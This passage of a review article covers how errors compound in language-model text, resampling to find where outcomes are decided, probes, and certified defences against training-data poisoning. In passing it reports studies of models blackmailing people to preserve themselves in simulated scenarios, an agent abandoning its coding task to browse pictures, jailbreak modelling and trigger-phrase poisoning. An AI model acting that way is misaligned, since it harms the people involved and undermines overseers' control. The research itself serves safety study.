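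The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps on either machine. Serval then planted a count that was ten too high at about step 100 and let the model continue. In all 20 runs, the count was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later, because the model kept correctly adding one to the wrong number. Under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, these turns would all be correct. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before every message, the model returned to the true count within two steps in all 20 runs.

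Recognising duplicates was harder. The error rate rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because the model increasingly flagged new codes as duplicates. To see whether earlier mistakes were responsible, Serval counted only steps with no error of any kind before them. The rate still rose, from about 0.1% to a little over 1%. That check is based on five late errors per machine, but it suggests that a model can get worse over a long task without self-conditioning.

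Irrelevant text can also cause errors. When a block of it came before each record, the count failed in all 20 runs. In a shorter version of the test, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant block alone and in 19 when Serval also added neutral text. It never failed when Serval replaced the neutral text with an exact reminder of the same length. With a single reminder after the first error, the count stayed right to the end in only 4 of 15 runs.

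### Changing only the earlier answer

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) isolated the effect of one token. Armstrong gave 22 open models pairs of questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess mainly a hobby?", and wrote the first answer for the model, as "Yes" in one conversation and "No" in the other. The two conversations were otherwise identical, so neither topic nor length could explain a difference in the second answer. The first answer shifted the second, sometimes in the same direction and sometimes in the opposite one.

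Armstrong also found that the planted answer changed each model's internal state along a direction largely shared across topics. Removing that direction left at most 17% of the planted answer's effect on later ones. The questions were matters of judgement, though, so the experiment shows that a model's earlier answers influence its later ones, but not that errors lead to more errors.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers as the model's own, then repeated the question. On multiple-choice tests, one wrong answer lowered the accuracy of three small open models by 10–42%, and five lowered it by 24–62%. The accuracy of three larger commercial models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also fell, by an average of 37% on spatial reasoning problems.

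Topic difficulty explains these results poorly, because how often a model had answered a question correctly on its own was only weakly related to how well it did after the planted errors. The longer conversation also doesn't explain which wrong answers the models chose. After ten planted errors, 75% to 99% of the wrong choices, depending on the model, matched the planted answer, which the researchers had picked at random. Much of this is copying, since the question never changed. The running-sum task tests something broader, because each turn has a different correct answer.

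### Whether reasoning first removes the effect

Sinha and colleagues found one group of models that did not self-condition. These were the Qwen3 models with reasoning mode switched on, which worked through the sum in hidden tokens before replying. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. One is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the answer right, which may weaken its tendency to continue whatever pattern it sees. The other is that the system deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each calculation afresh. The models' reasoning also did not refer back to their earlier answers.

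Simpler remedies were less effective. Instructing ordinary Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Asking them to recheck the total each turn helped at first, but the extra text soon filled the available context. Showing Gemma 3 only the most recent turns worked better, and shorter windows worked best. But a shorter window both reduces the length of the context and removes earlier errors, so this result doesn't separate the two causes. Limiting the window also suits this task unusually well, since the next total depends only on the last one.

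Reasoning offers less protection when the mistake is a whole argument. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems along with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check these before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10–20%. On ten competition problems, one wrong solution cut the accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 18%, but GPT-5's only from 88.8% to 88.1%. GPT-5's accuracy fell further, from 87.5% to 81.7%, on 13 problems from the following year's competition.

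Labelling the solution as wrong did not restore performance. In a number puzzle whose solutions can be drawn as trees, the models' new attempts resembled the wrong solution in structure more than attempts made without seeing it did. Correct solutions generally helped, so extra length can't be the main cause. Most of the wrong solutions came from other models, however, so the experiment tested the effect of faulty text in general as well as of a model's own mistakes. The results may also differ from the running-sum result because the models saw different kinds of text. Sinha and colleagues' histories contained only totals, which a reasoning model could ignore, while Cheng and colleagues' contained complete lines of argument that the model had to read to check.

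Errors can also arise within a model's reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took questions a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. In 45% of cases the model reached the right answer without correcting the error, in 27% it corrected the error, and in 28% the error led to a wrong answer. Under a simpler, rule-based scoring method, the share of errors that led to a wrong answer was 43%, so the estimate depends heavily on how the researchers classify the outcomes.

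Training can also reduce the effect. Nam and colleagues planted wrong answers in the prompts during reinforcement learning and rewarded the model for answering correctly anyway. Accuracy after planted errors was 43–60% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. But the training did not reliably help models improve on their own failed attempts, which may involve problems they are unable to solve.

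### Fabrications in ordinary replies

Planting errors in a model's text can show whether they cause later errors, but not how often errors follow one another in normal use. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) let models write freely about factual topics, split the replies into individual claims and used Claude with web search to check each one. The table shows how often a claim lacked support after a supported claim and after an unsupported one. It covers only replies that contained both kinds of claim, to exclude topics on which the model had full knowledge or none.

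| Model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

The difference column shows that an unsupported claim raises the chance of another by about 20 percentage points in models of every size from 1.7 billion parameters upwards. The ratio keeps rising with size because larger models make fewer errors after a supported claim. Chakrabarti concludes from the rising ratio that hallucinations snowball faster in bigger models, but the steady difference supports a weaker conclusion. Larger models were also more accurate overall, with 75% of Qwen3-32B's claims supported, compared with 37% of Qwen3-0.6B's.

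The table also can't show whether errors come from self-conditioning or from a hard topic. A reply about a minor politician might give the right country and party and then get three obscure dates wrong. That reply contains both kinds of claim, and its errors are next to each other, but the first wrong date may not have caused the second.

### Splitting disagreement into bias and variance

Chakrabarti also compared each model with a stronger one, called the oracle, token by token. Let $P_M(v)$ and $P_O(v)$ be the probabilities that the model and the oracle give to token $v$ after the same text. Their disagreement about that token is

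$$\delta(v) = \log P_M(v) - \log P_O(v)$$

Averaging over the tokens the model might write gives

$$E[\delta^2] = \big(E[\delta]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta]$$

The average $E[\delta]$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. Chakrabarti calls this average the bias, so the first term is the bias squared. The second term, the variance, measures how much the disagreement differs across possible tokens.

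Suppose a model is about to name someone's birthplace and gives "Paris" and "Lyon" a probability of 0.5 each, while the oracle gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The disagreement is −0.59 for Paris and 1.61 for Lyon. The average disagreement, or bias, is 0.51, so the squared bias is 0.26, while the variance is 1.21. Most of the squared disagreement therefore depends on which token the model draws. If it draws "Lyon", every later sentence follows from a birthplace with a probability of only 0.1 under the oracle.

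A program that reads only the model's probabilities can't calculate the variance. Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, is high when a distribution spreads its probability over many tokens. The model's entropy in this example would be the same if the oracle also gave each city 0.5, and then the bias and variance would both be zero. In Chakrabarti's measurements, the squared bias and the variance both shrank as models grew, but the squared bias shrank faster, so the variance's share of the total rose from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion.

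To test whether the variance causes errors, Chakrabarti changed the models' probabilities during generation. Wherever the oracle strongly preferred a token that the model underrated, the program reduced the variance while keeping the average disagreement fixed. This lowered the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the reply by 35–74% across six models. Increasing the variance did not help in the four models where the program could do so.

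These figures are an upper limit. Chakrabarti tried several settings and then reported the best one for each model, and four of the six models had only 20 to 23 replies each. The method also requires running the oracle alongside the model, and anyone who has the stronger model could use that instead.

A second version of the experiment reduced the variance only between one unsupported claim and the next, and prevented 21–60% of the second errors. But Chakrabarti had selected replies in which the second claim was unsupported, so any change that made the model draw new tokens would have removed some of these errors. In the table above, only half of Qwen3-8B's claims after an earlier error lacked support.

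All the models were open, had at most 32 billion parameters and ran without a reasoning mode, so the results may not hold for today's leading systems. The oracle can also be wrong. About a quarter of Qwen3-32B's own claims lacked support, and a model that disagrees with the oracle can be right.

### Why uncertainty gives less warning after the first error

Many hallucination detectors look for signs that a model is unsure. Chakrabarti's measurements suggest that these signs are brief. At the first unsupported claim, the model's uncertainty (measured as entropy) and its disagreement with the oracle both jumped. The rise in entropy halved in less than one token, while the average disagreement took about three tokens to halve and its standard deviation took about four. Both ended up close to their earlier levels, although the claim itself stays in the text for the rest of the reply.

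Planted errors can also make a model's answers less varied. Nam and colleagues asked models the same multiple-choice question 50 times and measured the entropy of the answers. For Gemma-2-2B, entropy fell from 0.89 with no planted answers to 0.14 with five wrong answers in its context, and to almost zero with ten. A detector that relies on variation between answers would flag almost nothing in such cases.

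Chakrabarti also tested a detector called semantic entropy, which generates 25 replies to the same prompt and measures how much they differ on a claim. It scored later errors in a run 28–34% lower than the first one, although the later ones were nearly four times as common. This may be because later claims are so specific to one reply that none of the 25 mention them, in which case the detector gives a low score. Self-conditioning probably doesn't explain the drop, because the 25 replies started from the prompt and did not contain the first error.

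Asking a model to rate its own confidence works no better. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, had four open models solve maths problems and state their confidence after each step. At the first wrong step, average confidence was still between 95% and 99.9%. The ratings scored between 0.50 and 0.56 at separating sound steps from those at or after an error, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

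The models did respond when Theron changed the rating. Setting it to 10% at the incorrect step raised the share of solutions that recovered by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points, compared with a rating of 95%. Inserting the same 10% rating after correct steps lowered the share of correct solutions by up to 22.8 points. Conditioning on earlier text can therefore help a model recover as well as mislead it, but for it to help, something has to identify the error first.

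### Whether the results apply to harmful conduct

None of these experiments measured harmful replies. The closest is a test by Nam and colleagues with 56 controversial claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to track their employees. Without any earlier answer, the models departed from their usual position in fewer than 5% of replies. They did so in 28% when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier answer and in 18% when it appeared as the user's. The effect extends from facts to opinions, but changing sides on a controversial question isn't harmful in itself.

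Harmful text in a model's reply could affect what the model writes next more or less than a factual error would. Safety training may counteract this effect. Earlier text could also make a model safer, if a reply that begins as a refusal is more likely to continue as one.

If one harmful passage is enough to make a reply unsafe, further harm later in the reply doesn't change the count of unsafe replies. Earlier text therefore affects how often replies are unsafe only when it is still harmless but makes harm more likely. In the example of two openings, the one that complied had this effect. Researchers could measure the effect with a version of Armstrong's design, giving a model the same harmful request with two openings of equal length and comparing how often the finished replies are harmful.

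## When in a reply the outcome is decided

Comparing two openings shows how much the start of a reply matters. To find where else the important choices lie, researchers can cut a finished reply after each token $t$ and estimate $q_t$ from the share of new endings that are harmful. This follows the Qwen3Guard method, except that the model that wrote the reply also writes the endings. Plotting $q_t$ against $t$ shows where the risk rose or fell.

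### Cutting a reply and writing the rest again

With $N$ continuations at each cut, the typical error in the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q_t(1-q_t)}{N}}$$

If the true risk is 0.5, the estimate is typically off by 5 percentage points with 100 continuations and by 16 with ten. The program has to draw the continuations at random, because greedy decoding from any point in a greedy reply reproduces the rest of that reply. Every outcome would then look settled from the first token.

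The method takes a lot of compute. In a reply of $T$ tokens, the part after the cut is about $T/2$ tokens long on average, so sampling $N$ continuations at every position takes about $NT^2/2$ tokens. For a 200-token reply and 100 continuations per cut, that is two million tokens, and doubling the length of the reply quadruples the total. Many researchers therefore cut only at the ends of sentences or at fixed fractions of the reply.

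In the example of the two openings, a reply that opens by complying has a risk of about 0.01 before its first token and 0.9 after it. A researcher who sampled 100 continuations at each cut would see about one harmful ending before that token and about 90 after it. In a reply that opens by refusing, the risk falls from 0.01 to 0.001, and 100 continuations at each cut would rarely reveal the change. A flat curve therefore shows that the tokens the model wrote made little difference to the risk, but other tokens in the same places might have made a large one.

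### Forking tokens

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) generated new continuations from tokens that the model could have written but didn't. They call a token a forking token if replacing it with a likely alternative leads to a very different outcome. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, most with about 30 questions. For each question they generated one greedy reply. At every position in that reply, they tried each token with a probability of at least 5% and generated 30 continuations from it. A second model extracted the final answers. Analysing one reply took about a million tokens and cost about $2.

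This gave a distribution of final answers at every position. Bigelow and colleagues measured how far each distribution had moved from the one at the start, then fitted straight lines to the curve. They used a statistical method to estimate how many breaks, or change points, the curve contained and where. The middle column of the table shows how many replies had at least one change point with 90% confidence.

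| Task | Replies with a change point | Average chance of avoiding every fork |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking coin flips | 0% | 20% |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 30% |
| Maths, multiple choice (AQuA) | 30% | 33% |
| Maths, open answers (GSM8K) | 27% | 18% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43% | 13% |
| Multi-step factual questions (HotpotQA) | 32% | 26% |
| Stories with two possible endings | 7% | 27% |

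One factual question depended on identifying an actress born on June 19, 1972. Up to token 34, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. Then the model named Mia Sara, who was born in 1967, and nearly all continuations from there ended with her name. In other cases, the most likely answer changed at a token that looked trivial. In one maths problem, it was $3,528 if the model wrote an opening bracket and $504 if it wrote "by".

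The right-hand column estimates the chance that a model sampling its tokens would complete the whole reply without choosing one that sharply shifts the outcome. With two possible answers, "sharply" means by more than about 42 percentage points. The coin-flip replies had no change points, yet the average chance of avoiding every such token was only 20%. As with the refusing opening, the outcome stayed steady along the path the model took, but other likely paths led to different outcomes.

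These figures may be exaggerated. Bigelow and colleagues weighted each continuation by its probability, although random sampling already makes likely continuations more common. One or two very likely continuations could then dominate a group of 30, making the estimates vary more than the true distribution.

None of the seven tasks involved harm. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) applied resampling to six kinds of behaviour, including whether a model complies with a harmful request. They cut each reply after every sentence and generated ten continuations from each cut. For one request, a small DeepSeek model went on to comply in seven of ten continuations when its first sentence began "Okay, so I need to" and in four of ten when it began "Alright, so I need to", a difference that chance alone could easily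 produce.

### Why an uncertain token may not matter

Because resampling takes so much compute, some researchers look for forks by finding positions where the next-token distribution has high entropy. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, explain why this is unreliable. They trained models to judge whether two numbers in company reports referred to the same fact. At some positions a model split its probability between near-synonyms such as "company" and "company's", so entropy was high even though the choice made no real difference to the reasoning. At others the choice was between "2023" and "2024", which could change the verdict.

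The method starts with the positions of highest entropy, replaces the token at each one with several likely alternatives, and generates continuations from each alternative. It keeps a position only if, for at least one alternative, the share of continuations that reach a different final answer is above a threshold, which excludes positions where the alternatives are only synonyms.

However, the method can't find a fork where entropy is low. An even split between two synonyms has an entropy of 1 bit. The choice between complying and refusing in the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, although it accounts for most of the risk. Bigelow and colleagues' 5% cut-off would also skip the complying opening. To find rare harmful outcomes, researchers have to test unlikely tokens too, which makes the search require even more computation.

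Similar wording also causes problems when researchers resample whole sentences, because they learn little about whether a sentence mattered if its replacement means the same thing. *Thought Anchors* (2025) therefore keeps only the resampled sentences that differ in meaning, and calculates the KL divergence between the distributions of final answers that follow the replacements and the original. By this measure, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than those that recalled a fact or did a calculation.

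*Thought Branches* (2025) applies resampling to simulated scenarios in which models appear to blackmail people to preserve themselves. A model may bring back a deleted idea a few sentences later, so the researchers resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out. Sentences about self-preservation had only a small effect on the final decision, though someone who read just one of these replies might have taken them to be the reason for the blackmail.

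### A theory of critical windows

A critical window is a short stretch of generation in which a feature of the final output is decided. The idea comes from work on image generators, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) proved, under certain assumptions, that features such as the type of object appear within limited intervals. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) removed those assumptions and extended the theory to models that write one token at a time.

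They treat a model's replies as a mixture of groups, or modes. With one harmful and one safe mode, the distribution of replies is

$$p = w_h\,p_h + w_s\,p_s$$

where $w_h$ and $w_s$ are the shares of harmful and safe replies. Their experiment draws a reply from one mode, removes the last $m$ tokens and has the full model complete it. If $m$ is small, a harmful reply will almost certainly stay harmful. If $m$ covers the whole reply, the new one is an ordinary reply to the prompt, with a risk of $q_0$. The critical window lies somewhere between.

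To locate it, Li and colleagues use the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Let $A$ be a group of replies, $B$ a group that contains $A$, and $C$ all the replies outside $B$. Write $p_A^{(m)}$ for the distribution of replies in $A$ after removing their last $m$ tokens. The theorem has two conditions:

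$$\mathrm{TV}\big(p_A^{(m)}, p_B^{(m)}\big) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{TV}\big(p_B^{(m)}, p_C^{(m)}\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon^2$$

If both hold, and the full model completes the shortened replies from $A$, the distribution $p_{A,m}$ of the new replies satisfies

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(p_{A,m},\, p_B\big) \le \varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\max(1, W)}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $W$ is the probability of $C$ divided by the probability of $B$. Suppose $A$ is stories about brown cats and $B$ is all stories about cats. If the cut removes every sign of the cat's colour but leaves it clear that the story is about a cat, the new endings will produce ordinary cat stories.

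In the proof, starting from $A$ instead of $B$ adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, because completing two sets of prefixes with the same model can't make them easier to tell apart. The full model may also continue a prefix from $B$ with an ending that belongs to $C$. The second condition limits how often this happens by ensuring that few prefixes could have come from either group.

Applying the theorem twice gives the two ends of the window for harmful replies. $T_{\text{after}}$ is the largest number of tokens we can remove while harmful and safe replies remain almost completely distinguishable. If we remove no more than this, new endings stay harmful. $T_{\text{before}}$ is the smallest number we can remove to make harmful replies look like any other reply. If we remove at least this many, new endings are harmful only as often as fresh replies to the prompt. Both numbers are distances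 from the end of the reply, so the larger one, $T_{\text{before}}$, marks the earlier position.

The bound is weak when harm is rare. If 1% of replies are harmful, $W$ is 99 for the harmful mode, and the factor in brackets is about 71. To keep the error below 0.1, $\varepsilon$ can be at most about 0.0014, so harmful and safe prefixes must be almost perfectly separated. The theorem gives no useful bound for the two-openings example, because a tenth of the harmful replies there begin with a refusal.

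Bayes' rule shows why rare harm needs such strong evidence:

$$\frac{q_t}{1-q_t} = \frac{q_0}{1-q_0} \times \frac{P(y_1,\dots,y_t \mid \text{harmful})}{P(y_1,\dots,y_t \mid \text{safe})}$$

The odds that a reply will be harmful, given its first $t$ tokens, are the starting odds multiplied by how many times as common those tokens are among harmful replies as among safe ones. In the example, the complying opening is about 890 times as common among harmful replies. That raises the odds from about 1:99 to 9:1, which is a risk of 0.9.

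### A short window and a long one

The window's width depends on how quickly the modes separate, and the theorem doesn't show that it is narrow. In their model of a jailbreak, Li and colleagues assume that harmful and safe replies look the same up to some position and become almost completely distinct within the next $k$ tokens. The window is then $k$ tokens wide, and if every safe reply starts with a refusal, it covers the first $k$ tokens of the reply.

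The same model also applies to a demonstration in which Anthropic's Claude stopped writing code and started looking at pictures of Yellowstone National Park. The window came partway through the task, when Claude first searched for the pictures.

Li and colleagues also model solving a maths problem as a random walk. Each step moves the solution one place towards the right answer or one place away. A strong solver steps the right way with probability $0.5+\Delta$ and a weak one with probability $0.5-\Delta$. After $n$ steps, the two are about $4\Delta n$ places apart on average, but chance scatters each of them by about $\sqrt{n}$. We can tell them apart reliably once the first quantity is clearly larger than the second, which takes a number of steps proportional to

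$$\frac{1}{\Delta^2}$$

When $\Delta$ is 0.05, the direction of the walk identifies the solver correctly about 84% of the time after 100 steps and 98% after 400. Halving $\Delta$ quadruples the number of steps needed for the same accuracy.

The formula does not include the solution's total length. For $\Delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.015$, the window in Li and colleagues' result ends at about 1,800 steps. That is less than 2% of a 100,000-step solution, but a 1,000-step solution would finish before the window ended. Each step changes the odds by a factor of only about 1.2, so no single step is decisive and a window can exist without a forking token.

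### Windows in reasoning tasks

To test the theory, Li and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B fill in five blanks, each with a choice of two words, such as "Pirate" or "Ninja". They knew exactly where each choice would first become visible. Across 10,000 generations, the probability of reproducing the original answers jumped at those positions, as predicted.

They then gave Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B 400 questions from each of seven reasoning benchmarks. They cut each solution at several points along its length, generated 100 continuations from each cut, and recorded how often these reached the original answer. They counted a rise of more than 50 percentage points from one cut to the next as a critical window. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they found critical windows in 42% of Llama's solutions, 30% of Phi's and 17% of Qwen's.

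Solutions with a window were less accurate for every model on every benchmark, by 3 to 73 percentage points. If a model gives the same answer more than half the time from the start, that answer's probability can't rise by more than 50 points unless it falls first. Windows therefore appear mainly on questions that the model answers inconsistently, which are probably also the ones it tends to get wrong. So the lower accuracy doesn't show that windows cause mistakes.

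### Whether the outcome is settled before the model writes

The theory describes a model's replies as a mixture of harmful and safe ones, but it does not require the model to choose a mode first and then write to match. Anyone can sort finished replies into these two groups, even if the outcome depended on the last token.

A model's ability to decide in advance is also limited. The network gives the same next-token distribution whenever it reads the same text, so it can't make a random choice before the first token and keep it hidden. If the outcome is settled at that point, the prompt must have settled it, so $q_0$ must be close to 0 or 1.

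Kortukov and colleagues found many prompts that did not settle the outcome. They sampled ten replies to each prompt, and for 23% to 88% of prompts, depending on the model and the behaviour, the replies did not all show the same behaviour. For the remaining prompts all ten agreed, which suggests that the prompt had largely settled the outcome, but ten replies are too few to rule out rare harmful ones.

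Other evidence for early decisions comes from probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to read information from a network's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a simple probe for yes-or-no questions. Researchers average the activations at the last token of the prompt, separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". The difference between the two averages is a direction, and the probe measures how closely the activations for a new question align with it.

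*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) used a probe to predict whether reasoning models would call an external tool. In some cases the probe predicted the decision with high confidence before the model had written any reasoning. Shifting the activations along the direction for that decision changed the model's choice in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning that followed often justified the new choice, so it could not have determined that choice.

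When a question has a right answer, how early a model settles on its answer depends on how hard the question is. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. On questions that mostly required recall, a probe could often identify the final answer near the start of the reasoning, well before another model could by reading the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose gradually during the reasoning.

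Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, stopped models after each sentence of their reasoning and forced them to answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise in confidence from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The sentence with the largest rise came 43–68% of the way through GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, but only 13–23% of the way through the reasoning of Google's Gemma 4. Later sentences often expressed doubt or rechecked the result without changing the answer. The researchers left out problems that the models could solve without reasoning, so the study excludes many of the earliest decisions.

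Scalena and colleagues also changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning. With 20% of the numbers changed, the answer stayed the same in 95% of cases if the changes came after the key sentence and in 61% if they came before it. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because when they changed the earlier numbers they also removed all the later reasoning, where the model might have caught the errors.

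*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked the probabilities of the two possible verdicts while Qwen3-4B worked through simple arithmetic questions. The model's preference became stable an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the model stated its verdict, which came 37 to 54 tokens into the reply. This also happened when the verdict was wrong. Changing the model's activations shifted the preference but did not reliably change the written answer.

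Two further results seem to conflict. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two small Qwen models after the first step of school maths problems. At that point, the models got less than 5% as many answers right as they did with full reasoning. Yet *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that probes can predict from the first few tokens of a solution whether it will be correct.

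The two findings are compatible because forcing an answer and resampling the rest of the reply measure different things. A model that has added three of ten numbers can't give the total yet, but it may reach the right total almost every time if it continues. Forced answering would place the decision near the end, while resampling would show that the outcome was nearly certain from the start. Resampling is more relevant to safety because $q_t$ concerns how the reply will end if the model continues.

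### Finding the window in time

A narrow window makes a reply easier to explain, because an analyst can focus on a few tokens or a single sentence. It can also make a harmful reply easier to prevent. In the example of the two openings, lowering the probability of complying from 0.01 to 0.001 cuts the total risk by about 80%, even though the change affects only one token. In the random walk, changing one step would have almost no effect.

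Resampling shows where the window was only after the model has finished the reply. A system could resample while the model writes, but generating 100 continuations at every token would make each reply far too slow and expensive.

Probes need much less compute, since they read activations that the network computes anyway. Kortukov and colleagues trained probes to predict $q_t$ for each behaviour. The probes correctly identified whether the behaviour was more likely than not in 64% to 91% of cases. For refusals and other free-form replies, the predicted probability was typically off by 0.1 to 0.2, which is too imprecise to distinguish a risk of 0.01 from one of 0.1. Probes trained only on finished answers did worse, especially early in the reasoning, because they had learned to recognise behaviour already present in the text.

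Scalena and colleagues' probes usually detected the key sentence within two sentences of its end, but they identified the exact sentence in at most 27% of cases. A short delay hardly matters if the aim is to save computing time by ending the reasoning early, but a system meant to change the outcome has to act before the outcome is decided.

A developer can avoid this search if the outcome is decided in the same part of most replies. For refusals, that is often the opening words, where safety training also has most of its effect. But when an agent wanders off its task halfway through, as in the Yellowstone demonstration, the developer has no fixed position at which to intervene.

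## What can be guaranteed about generated text

Researchers can sometimes prove that no attack of a given size will change a classifier's answer. They call such a proof a certificate. One kind covers poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate shares, trains one model on each and lets the models vote on every input.

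A fixed rule assigns each training example to a share, based only on the example's own content. Adding or removing one example therefore affects one share and at most one vote. A changed vote can take one vote from the leading label and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the leader has $V_1$ votes and the runner-up $V_2$, the prediction survives any $k$ changes to the training data as long as

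$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k+1$$

With 20 models, a 15–5 vote survives changes to four training examples, and even a unanimous vote survives only nine. The proof assumes that an attacker who changes one example in a share controls the vote of the model trained on that share, so it holds for every method of attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against nine added or removed training images.

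### Why the certificate fails token by token

A group of language models could vote on each token in the same way. Suppose 20 models cast these votes (the numbers are invented):

| Token | Votes for the winner | Votes for the runner-up | Changes this vote survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 19 | 1 | 8 |

As Ghitu and Wicker point out, the certificate for any token assumes that all earlier tokens are fixed. Token 4's certificate covers up to eight changed examples, but only if the first three tokens stay the same. A single changed example could produce a tie in the vote on token 3 and alter that token. The models would then choose token 4 after a different prefix, for which nobody has counted the votes.

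They fix this by certifying the opening of a reply only against the smallest number in the last column up to that point. The first two tokens together withstand four changes, because four changes can't alter token 1, so the models vote on token 2 after the expected prefix, and four changes can't alter that vote either. Adding token 3 lowers the number to zero, where it stays for the rest of the reply, however decisive the later votes are. The method also slows generation, because every model has to wait for the result of each vote before voting on the next token.

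### Stability and validity

Ghitu and Wicker call this guarantee stability: no token changes. It suits laboratory instructions, where using 2.2 g of a chemical instead of 2.3 g could matter. It is too strict for their kitchen-cleaning example, where only a change such as adding ammonia to the bleach matters. For such cases they define validity, which guarantees that an attacker can't make the models produce anything from a list of harmful outputs.

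Validity can be much harder to break. Suppose that after "bleach and", ten models vote for "water", seven for "warm", two for "cold" and one for "ammonia". An attacker needs to change only two votes to make "warm" win, but six to make "ammonia" win outright. The way to do this with the fewest changes is to switch votes from "water" to "ammonia" until "water" is level with "warm", then switch votes from both. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, uses this strategy to calculate how many votes must change for a given harmful token to win.

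They tested both guarantees on three open models with one to four billion parameters. They split a public dataset of human preferences between answers into 20 parts and trained a copy of each model on each part. The table shows the average number of tokens they could certify.

| Guarantee | One changed example | Nine changed examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | 8 | about 1 |
| Validity | 20–25 | 8–9 |
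| Validity across a group of prompts | 26–27 | 21–23 |

The stability figures use a run-off vote between the two leading tokens, which worked better than a single vote. Eight tokens are about six words, which is enough for the opening of a refusal.

The validity figures are for specific wordings. For each prompt, the researchers took an unsafe answer from the dataset, gave the models its first few tokens and checked whether an attacker could make them produce the next token. A paraphrase would need its own certificate, and nobody can list every harmful phrasing. The last row is higher because the attacker has to spread one budget across many prompts. That row's figure limits how many prompts an attack can affect at once, but doesn't show which ones are safe.

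The method gave stronger results when the models called a software tool. With 50,000 training examples split into 500 shares, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to cause a different valid call in the median test case. That is close to the most that 500 votes can guarantee. The task resembles classification, because the training data covered only 150 tools and the certificate had to rule out only other valid calls. The models chose the right tool 67% of the time. On one graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds, against 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Training only the last three layers made the system about six times faster, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

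Voting can also help against attacks too large for the certificate. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data so that a trigger phrase would make a model bring up a chosen topic, such as Tesla. The attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against single models but less than 6% against the group of 20.

These certificates show only that poisoning can't change the output, so a model that writes harmful text after training on clean data could still be certified. They also don't cover attacks through the prompt. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) addresses prompt attacks on classifiers by having a language model classify many randomly reworded copies of an input and taking the most common label. This method can guarantee, with high confidence, that the label stays the same if an attacker replaces up to a certain number of words, but the guarantee covers only a single label.

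### How small differences per token add up

A developer might instead test one model thoroughly and show that the deployed model behaves almost identically. The two often differ slightly, because companies compress models to save money or run them on different software. Let $P$ be the distribution of complete replies from the tested model and $Q$ the distribution from the deployed one. The total variation distance between them limits how much their rates of harm can differ:

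$$|P(\text{harmful}) - Q(\text{harmful})| \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

It is easier to compare the models one token at a time. KL divergence makes this simple because, as Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, the divergence between complete replies is the sum of the expected divergences at each token:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} E_{y_{<t}\sim P}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_t\,\|\,Q_t)\big]$$

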